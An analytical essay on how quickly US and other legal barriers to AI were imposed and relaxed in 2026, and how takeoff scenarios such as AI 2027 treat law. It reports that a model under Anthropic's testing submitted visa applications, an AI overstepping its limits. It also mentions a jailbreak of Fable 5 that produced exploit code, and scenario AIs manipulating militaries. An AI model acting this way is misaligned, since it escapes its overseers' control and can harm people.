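In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company held it back from wide release, and officials began drafting an order that would let the government examine such models early. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to endanger that lead, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026).

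Trump signed a revised version of the order 12 days later. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the earlier draft would have asked developers to share models up to 90 days before release, and that the signed order cut this to 30. Fear of China therefore seems to have shortened the proposed review by two thirds without stopping it. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes participation as voluntary in the draft too, so the retreat was smaller than it sounds.

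Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary arrangement for "covered frontier models". The head of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as covered. Under the arrangement, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government would help choose those partners.

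Under one clause of the order, nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new AI models. But the clause limits only its own section, and another part of the order preserves all of the agencies' existing powers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that the clause does not address export controls, and that a model with advanced hacking abilities would be a strong candidate for them. The Commerce Department imposed that kind of control ten days after Trump signed the order.

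### The 18-day shutdown

On June 9 Anthropic released two newer models built on the same system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

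Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon raised its concerns with the government, and the administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic's chief executive had also reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

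A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Effective immediately, it required a license before any foreign national could use either model in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

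Lutnick could act this fast because he didn't need anyone else's agreement. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the department's head of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Lutnick relied partly on a 2018 law on emerging technologies, using a power the department had apparently never used before.

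His legal authority was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly need if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

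These doubts made little difference at first, because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and Anthropic complied the same day. In March, the company had won an injunction against the Defense Department's supply-chain-risk label 27 days after the president's order. At that pace, an injunction against the June shutdown would have come nine days after the shutdown ended.

Pressure to lift the controls built within days. By June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. On June 18, a letter from Congress, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), warned the department about the precedent for other developers. Meanwhile, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day.

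The department removed the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

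In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The relaxation lag was therefore 18 days, but the company was not quite back in the position it had held on June 11.

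It is unclear whether the shutdown made anyone safer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company also found that every other model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the flaw was minor, but Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion.

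The government's reasons for lifting the controls are also unclear. Several news outlets suggested that officials feared foreign rivals would catch up while a leading American model was offline. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats this as journalists' analysis, because no official gave that explanation. It may well be true, but officials may instead have been satisfied with the new filter and the promises, so the episode doesn't prove that a race with China brings barriers down.

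The use lag was only a day because customers already had accounts and had been using Fable 5 earlier that month. A hospital using an AI for the first time would need much longer.

The controls also affected development, which was unusual. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a license to use its newest models. In a fast takeoff driven by AI systems that do AI research, a control like this could slow that research, at least at a company with many foreign researchers.

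### A delay without an order

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked for this. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news". Twelve days later, on July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes all three statements.

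The formal control on Mythos 5 lasted 14 days before the first exemptions, and an informal request delayed GPT-5.6 for nearly as long. No official published an order imposing the GPT-5.6 delay or a decision ending it, so a researcher who timed barriers only by legal acts would miss it.

### The unpublished framework

The White House says the framework required by the June order was complete by the August 1 deadline. Sixty days is much shorter than the one to four years an ordinary federal rule usually takes, but the framework is not formally binding, so officials did not have to take public comments or defend their reasoning. They showed it to invited companies on August 4 and did not publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), while smaller developers did not know whether it would apply to them.

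Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, a model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

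The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that limits on closed models would soon fail unless the government extended them to open ones, which it has so far declined to do. A determined hacker can therefore wait for an open model to catch up. A company that keeps its model closed may also wait a month longer than a rival that gives its model away. Another possible gap is that a major developer could decline to take part, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July.

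On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on internal safety controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centers that day.

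Oversight has become more detailed since then. Trump announced an AI task force on October 4. Its first action followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). By mid-October the task force was telling AI companies to report such incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

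The accord contained no dates. On December 3, after a meeting with the task force, the White House announced that each company would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted on December 6 that the pledges remained voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline to finish their work.

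### Licensing in disguise?

Two think tanks with different politics dispute that the process is voluntary. The libertarian Cato Institute calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than an open one, because companies have no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a longer article on Lawfare, makes a similar case, but Conner also wrote the Center's article, so it adds detail more than independent support.

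The administration's June order disclaims any mandatory license. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the outside lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues likewise called the American approach "comparatively light-touch", but warned that companies that did not take part might find it harder to win government contracts.

The critics have the stronger argument about June and July. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post quoted by Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI agreed to a request to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing a competitor lose its best models overnight, when refusing would have been hard. Their argument is weaker for the autumn accord, which relies mainly on companies to supervise themselves and gives no official the power to delay a release.

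The review causes little delay compared with other barriers. If every major model waited the full 30 days, the public would always be about a month behind the newest models. That would matter in a one-year takeoff, but getting permission for an AI to practice medicine can take years.

Cato, the Center for American Progress and Anthropic want Congress to replace the current arrangement with a statutory process. Two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are early attempts at one. A statute would probably make sudden shutdowns rarer, because officials would have to give reasons and face court review. It might also make restrictions last longer, because officials may have to follow a formal procedure to lift them too.

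### Why other barriers would not fall in 18 days

The June controls were about as easy to remove as a legal barrier can be. One official had created them by letter and could end them the same way. They were less than three weeks old, so no profession or industry had come to depend on them. The government had to negotiate with only one company, which could offer a technical fix.

By contrast, a state law that reserves prescribing for doctors has stood for decades, doctors defend it, and a legislature has to vote to change it. Lutnick's letters restored worldwide access to Fable 5 but did not change what the model could legally do in an American clinic, and an executive order alone could not have changed that either.

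Washington faced pressure for more rules as well as fewer. Rivalry with China probably shortened the proposed review and may have helped end the shutdown. But fear of hackers prompted the review, and incidents in testing have since led to reporting and audits. Before 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the government access to major new models ahead of release, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August a larger group of companies agreed to the new framework.

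## Why military rules loosen before consumer rules

Three days after signing the June order on reviewing new AI models, President Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies, in a memorandum, to adopt AI faster and remove rules that slowed them down. Neither document made it easier for a civilian hospital to use AI. This is selective relaxation, in which a government lifts rules for some users or purposes and keeps them for others. Military rules often go first because fewer people have to agree to the change and fewer can block it.

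### How few people have to agree

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department wrote for itself. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and a later official could replace it in the same way. The directive only sets out when a system is autonomous enough to need an extra formal review before development, as an article in Lawfare explains. It doesn't ban any weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, so the decision lag for a single weapon could be one day. Nobody could grant such a waiver to the hospital with the diagnostic AI, which needs permission from several bodies.

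Lawsuits are also less of a threat to military rule changes. A doctor whose patients switch to an AI could probably challenge the waiver that allowed it. But the people most at risk from an autonomous weapon are usually foreigners on a battlefield, and American judges rarely hear challenges to targeting decisions. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a father's lawsuit to stop the government from killing his son, an American cleric in Yemen, ruling that the father lacked standing and that the decision belonged to the elected branches. Suppliers sometimes do better in court. Anthropic, for example, won an injunction in California.

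Secrecy limits political opposition to military waivers, because voters can't object to a waiver they never hear about. A Pentagon spokesperson told the trade news site DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Almost three years later, DefenseScoop (2026) still found the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive. Utah's Doctronic pilot, by contrast, was in the news from its launch and soon met objections.

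Finally, rivalry gives military officials a stronger reason to loosen rules than it gives consumer regulators. Some defense leaders have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Better medical AI in China would not endanger American hospitals in the same way.

### What the June memorandum changed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden had issued in October 2024. NSM-25 came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, singled out high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum precautions, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. The president removed all of these limits by signing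 a single memorandum.

The memorandum gives agencies a general duty to speed up their use of AI, partly by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It doesn't define an unnecessary barrier, so agency heads will largely decide what counts as one. It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. The memorandum also gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers.

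The memorandum still requires agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test and verify it. Officials had 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. However, the memorandum sets no minimum score for a system and no penalty for an agency that tests badly. It also includes a clause, routine in presidential documents, that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court, which leaves outsiders with little means of enforcing the testing duties.

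The memorandum loosened rules for the military but tightened them for AI suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and exceptions can last no more than a year. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or significantly change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

The Pentagon had already begun this process on January 9, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy under which suppliers would have to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that don't come from a statute, and set a goal of giving the department new models within 30 days of their public release. A board like this could remove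 many military barriers because the department had created them itself.

### The real lags

The 90-day deadline fell on September 3 and the 120-day deadline on October 3. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met either. On December 2, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's plans for autonomous weapons without mentioning a revised directive. That is weak evidence of a delay, since the department may have made the change quietly or put the important parts in a classified annex. If it had still not issued an update by December 5, the update had already taken 183 days, about twice the 90 days allowed.

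A single official can sign a new definition in a minute, but someone has to write it first, and officials may disagree about what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for a limited update. *Defining Autonomy* favors a broader change that would treat the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

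| Military rule or step | Start | What followed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum on national security AI | Jan. 23, 2025: Trump orders an end to Biden's AI rules | Trump rescinded it on June 5, 2026 | 498 days |
| Autonomous weapons directive | June 5, 2026: order to update it | Due Sept. 3; unclear whether issued by Dec. 5 | At least 183 days if still not issued |
| Procurement processes for AI models | June 5, 2026: order to update them | Due Oct. 3; outcome unclear | Unknown |
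| Guidance on AI-assisted software | Aug. 31, 2026: signature | Took effect Sept. 8 | 8 days |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Sept. 30, 2026: announcement | Initial operations planned by Oct. 1, 2027 | About a year |

The 8-day figure comes from Harper (2026), *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. It covers only the time from signature to effect and excludes drafting time.

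The 498 days are more surprising. Three days after taking office, Trump told officials to end the measures Biden had adopted to regulate advanced AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). He could have rescinded the national security memorandum that week, but it survived for more than sixteen months. It may have lasted because it wasn't much of an obstacle and also encouraged agencies to use AI.

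The new command is slower because Hegseth needs authorization from Congress to create a unified combatant command with its own special powers. But the project's leaders wrote in their November memo that, without legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress could therefore limit the command's powers by doing nothing, though a smaller version might still start.

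The Pentagon has also been trying to approve weapons that shoot down drones more quickly. A spokesperson for the task force in charge said it would not accept a "slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth then had to issue a corrected copy of recent counter-drone guidance, as Vincent reported in November (2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). An agency that can rewrite its own rules can also correct its mistakes quickly.

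Even in the military, permission to use AI has not led everyone to use it. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) found in June that adoption was still below 50 percent. The claimed increase may only mean that use was low to begin with.

### Did the memorandum loosen anything?

Supporters and critics disagree about how much changed. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to get the best AI to soldiers and intelligence staff while keeping clear lines of accountability. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed it on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. But Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed.

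In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, separately assess the memorandum and mostly approve of it. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks it treats both speed and safeguards as requirements. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities, sees "more continuity than change" in the actual policy and thinks an update to the weapons directive is sensible, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to apply the rules on accountability. Both want Congress to play a larger role.

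Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, sees the June directives as a turn toward caution. He says Trump's earlier AI policy mostly removed restrictions, whereas the memorandum requires rigorous testing and prohibits unlawful surveillance. These promises do little to reassure EPIC, because the memorandum barely explains how agencies should keep them and replaces none of the old framework's specific limits.

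EPIC has the better argument about legal barriers. A specific prohibition stops an agency even when its leaders want to go ahead, but a duty to make AI "reliable" lets them decide whether they have done enough. Horowitz may still be right that daily practice changed little, especially if agencies kept following the old precautions out of habit.

Oversight can also weaken while the rules stay in place. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes an October report by the GAO, the government's audit office. The Pentagon's division for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. A council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because, officials said, they were busy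 with other priorities.

Testing faces a similar problem. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its independent test office by two thirds. The Pentagon would still have to test, but with fewer people to do it. Reviews could slow down, or officials could make them easier to pass. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), worried about the second outcome, asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would protect American and allied troops if a rapid rewrite of the directive shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their own judgment.

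### Maven and the school at Minab

The military was already using AI in war before the June memorandum. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article from November 2026, reports that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the war began.

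A civilian regulator responded much faster to a far smaller accident. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later. The accident happened on a public street, and the state could act without proving that AI in general was unsafe. Outsiders have trouble showing that a military accident calls for a new rule when the evidence is secret.

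### Patients, therapists and the EU

In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne. According to Bruce, a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

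This is a careful way to relax a rule, because each step depends on experience with real patients, but it is also very narrow. Passing the 500th patient would not let the AI treat asthma, and a patient in Idaho would still need a doctor's prescription. An AI company would need permission from dozens of states to offer acne treatment nationwide, whereas the defense secretary can change a policy at every American base with one decision.

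Other states added barriers in 2025. Nevada barred AI from providing mental health care, and Illinois barred it from providing therapy or making treatment decisions, though licensed therapists in Illinois may still use it for administrative work. Both bans are statutes, which a governor can't repeal alone. Nevada's legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, so its next regular chance to repeal the ban is in 2027.

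The European Union's AI Act has from the start exempted AI that companies or governments supply or use solely for military, defense or national security purposes. The EU treaties generally leave national security to member countries, so each can set its own rules for military AI. The act would apply if a government later used a military system for civilian policing.

Civilian systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to meet requirements for risk management, records and human oversight from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these requirements until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers later agreed to postpone them. A hospital's diagnostic AI would have more time to comply with the AI Act, but it would still have to comply with the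 separate law on medical devices.

### Where the pattern fails

The European postponement shows that civilian rules can loosen without a war or a recession, even when many governments must agree. But no profession had come to depend on the postponed duties, just as none had on the June export controls. The duties had not yet taken effect, and the approaching deadline forced lawmakers to decide.

Some civilian rules also loosened before their military equivalents. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, while Biden's national security memorandum lasted until June 2026. But the order had mostly required developers to report to the government, so revoking it allowed little work that AI had been barred from doing. Utah's waiver for Doctronic is a better counterexample, since the pilot began five months before Trump signed his own national security memorandum.

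Civilians were years ahead of the military in access to ordinary chatbots. Anyone could use ChatGPT from November 2022, but the Space Force told its staff in 2023 to stop using such tools on government systems because of security concerns. The Pentagon opened its own department-wide platform only in December 2025. Even to draft an email with AI, a soldier needs an approved network and an approved supplier. The June memorandum's procurement section orders agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

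Not all military rules give way easily. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been in the weapons directive since 2012 and survived a revision in 2023, although critics complain that nobody has clearly defined it. That vagueness may be one reason it has lasted, because it gives officials so much discretion that they rarely have to choose between obeying the rule and getting the weapon they want.

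Military medicine is another exception. Federal law lets a military doctor licensed in one state practice in any other, so the department is already exempt from part of the state licensing system. But the same statute bars military health professionals from treating patients independently without a license. Hegseth could buy the diagnostic AI for an army hospital and order doctors to consult it, but he probably could not let it practice alone unless Congress changed the law. The most important factor is who made the rule and who can change it, and one person is more likely to control a military rule than a consumer rule.

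Congress might reduce that control. On June 10, five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to Liang, it would require systems to let a human supervise and stop them, to record how they select targets, and to have fail-safes for returning to manual control. It would also create a register of failures and near misses and prohibit autonomous systems from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Republican majority accepted text that came largely from a Democratic bill, even though the same bill urges the military to use autonomous weapons as much as possible.

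The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and Liang calls the Senate text's prospects uncertain. If the Senate text became law, a defense secretary could no longer drop the review by signing a new directive and would have to ask Congress, much as the hospital has to wait for its state legislature.

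## How published takeoff scenarios treat the law

Military rules also loosen before consumer rules in the best-known published scenario of a fast takeoff. No such takeoff has happened, so scenarios are among the few detailed accounts of what governments might do during one, though most include little about law.

The most detailed published scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. In October 2027 the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

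Two papers from Forethought present arguments rather than stories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) asks how institutions would cope if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how fast robots could build more robots. *Situational Awareness*, the oldest of these works, is a long essay from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thought AI could match human experts by 2027.

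The table asks the same questions of each.

| Work | Legal barrier | Who lifts it | When | For whom | Courts, states and professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, both endings | Military procurement rules | Defense Department, through a special contract | Late 2026, though integration stays slow | Armed forces | No part |
| Same, race ending | Rules on factories and laboratories | US and Chinese governments | 2028 | Users of special economic zones | No part |
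| Same, race ending | Drug approval | Nobody; the FDA works faster | 2028 | Makers of new medicines | No part |
| Same, slowdown ending | Rules on factories | US and Chinese governments | Announced in February 2028, running by May | Users of special economic zones | No part |
| Same, slowdown ending | Drug approval | Nobody; AI joins the FDA's staff | By October 2028 | Makers of new medicines | No part |
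| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Bureaucracy that hinders government use of AI | Officials, as a recommendation | Before the takeoff | Government agencies | Liability for AI agents is an open question |
| Davidson and Hadshar | "Regulation", not specified | Nobody | No estimate | Nobody | No part |
| Aschenbrenner | Permits for power plants and transmission lines | Federal government, as a recommendation | As soon as possible | Builders of data centers and power plants | Utility regulators are an obstacle |

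### Zones for factories, a queue for medicines

In *AI 2027*, an AI that codes better than the best human engineer arrives in March 2027. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives that December. OpenBrain keeps its strongest models inside the company during those nine months, so rules on deployment hardly affect them.

In the race ending of AI 2027, the rules start to matter in mid-2028, when OpenBrain releases a superintelligent model to the public. New medicines appear every week and pass through the FDA at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed". The AIs in the United States and China each persuade their own military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments respond by creating special economic zones for new factories and laboratories, where "red tape is waived". By the end of the year, the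 zones are producing a million robots a month.

The government suspends the rules that slow its weapons program but leaves the rules on medicines in place. This selective relaxation fits the record of past emergencies fairly well.

The zones come earlier in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain shuts down a dangerous model in late 2027 and loses its lead, and the president then decides to try to beat China outright. The US and China announce zones in February 2028, two months before superintelligence arrives in this ending, and have them running by May. By October, superintelligent AI is helping to staff the FDA.

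The lag before the law is relaxed depends on when the pressure is taken to begin. If it begins in August 2027, when the White House realizes that AI now dominates AI research, the zones follow about six months later in the slowdown ending and perhaps a year later in the race ending. Counting from the superhuman coder in March makes each lag five months longer. Six months is much longer than the 11-day median for the past emergencies in which officials lifted a rule, but most of those officials were using a power they already had. For a new statute on this scale, six months would be quick.

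Drugs also reach approval faster than "excruciatingly slow" suggests. Both endings have cures for many or most diseases by the end of 2029, so a drug that the AI designed in mid-2028 would have to get through testing and approval in about eighteen months. That normally takes many years from the first human trial, so the FDA seems slow in the story only because invention has become so fast.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say which part of the drug process speeds up. An AI could read an FDA application in minutes, but human trials take up most of the time, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives them as an example of research that is hard to accelerate. Eighteen months might be possible if Congress accepted smaller or simulated trials, as officials in effect did for some products during the pandemic. That would be a change in the law, and the scenario doesn't mention one.

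### Which law would create the zones?

Neither ending explains how the United States sets up its zones. A president could not do it alone, because factories are subject to federal environmental and workplace laws as well as state and local ones, so Congress would probably have to act.

Congress has exempted construction projects from other laws before. The REAL ID Act of 2005 lets the homeland security secretary waive any legal requirement that would slow the building of barriers at the border. Challengers can raise only constitutional claims and must file within 60 days. If Congress passed a similar law for robot factories, officials could open a zone for them within days of the vote, and courts would have little chance to stop it.

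Getting the legislature's vote might be harder. In 2021 Nevada's governor backed a plan to let technology companies with large landholdings form their own local governments. Within months legislators replaced the plan with a study, and the main company behind it gave up that autumn. But this happened in peacetime, without pressure from a foreign rival, and a frightened legislature would probably be more willing to approve such a plan.

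Astral Codex Ten defends the zones as a natural solution once superintelligences exist alongside an unchanged economy. The government could give the AIs some land, even in a desert, and let them cover it with factories. But the essay concedes that human workers would have to build the first robots in existing car factories, most of which are in ordinary cities. It suggests zones of a few blocks in Detroit. People live next to those blocks, and a plant there would still need the city's water, roads and power.

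A zone would not help the hospital with the diagnostic AI. A factory can move to a desert and ship its products out, but medical care falls under the law of the state where the patient is. An AI doctor in a Nevada zone could talk to a patient in Ohio by video but would have no right to prescribe there.

The scenario bases its speed partly on industrial conversion in the Second World War. Astral Codex Ten cites Willow Run, the bomber factory that the government asked Ford to build, which was producing a bomber an hour three years after the request. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligence could manage such a conversion in about a year, though one co-author admits to being skeptical. Willow Run is better evidence of how fast industry can convert than of how fast the law can change. Congress relaxed the rules on war contracts eleven days after Pearl Harbor, so changing the law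 took up very little of those three years.

### Public anger and almost no new law

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, by October 2027 AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and most Americans disapprove of OpenBrain. A leaked memo about a misaligned model causes a scandal, Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority. In the slowdown ending, voters in the 2028 primaries mostly want AI to stop, and every candidate promises to be tough on OpenBrain's leaders.

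In "AI 2027", Congress passes nothing except some payments for displaced workers. No state bans AI from a profession, and no licensing board objects. The new controls come from the executive branch, which requires security clearances, wiretaps employees, and amends OpenBrain's military contract to set up an oversight committee.

This seems to be the least plausible part of the scenario's treatment of the law. Nevada and Illinois restricted AI therapy in 2025, when AI was far weaker and few therapists had lost their jobs to it. With unemployment rising in an election year, dozens of legislatures would probably pass similar laws. These laws would not slow OpenBrain's research, so the takeoff could still happen, but they would make the economy of 2028 quite different.

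Later in the scenario, once superintelligence is public, tax revenue soars and AI advisers manage the transition so well that "people are happy to be replaced". Professionals who expect to become rich have little reason to defend their licenses, so they might stop resisting replacement. But the job losses come many months before the money, and a law that a legislature passes in those months would stay in force until someone repealed it.

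Even a quarter of remote jobs could go to AI without any legal barrier falling, because much remote work, such as programming and customer service, needs no license.

### Courts that nobody uses

Courts appear mainly in footnotes. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that Congress and the courts could not stop the AI company OpenBrain because both are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. They call the executive branch "basically the only actor that can stop them". It can also help the company by cutting red tape and overriding state laws, although a president usually needs Congress to override state laws.

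The largest legal act in AI 2027 occurs in the scenario's slowdown ending. In November 2027, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of five rival American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 percent. AI 2027 acknowledges that this would be a legal nightmare if the companies resisted. In the scenario, their leaders accept token payments and don't sue because they get a place in the new project.

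Real companies have been less willing to comply than the companies in these scenarios. In 2026 Anthropic sued ten days after the president told federal agencies to stop using its products. Even if five chief executives agreed to a deal, their shareholders might not, because they would lose very valuable assets for little money. But a lawsuit might not stop the transfer in time. Anthropic complied with the June export controls on the day it received them.

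### Why the authors leave so much out

The main defense for leaving out legal barriers is that companies can complete AI research internally before anyone needs a permit. Aschenbrenner made the same argument in 2024 when he wrote that AI did not have to automate everything, only AI research. This is a good reason to leave medical boards out of a scenario's account of 2027, but not out of its account of 2028, when the same AI enters the economy.

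Aschenbrenner did discuss the rules on building power projects at length, because they affected AI development directly. He complained that environmental review, utility regulation and permitting could stretch a project from a few years to a decade, and he called for broad deregulation so that companies could build data centers in the United States. Thirteen months later, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to react to AI as it had to Covid in the spring of 2020, when the country went from complacency to lockdowns and trillions of dollars in spending within weeks.

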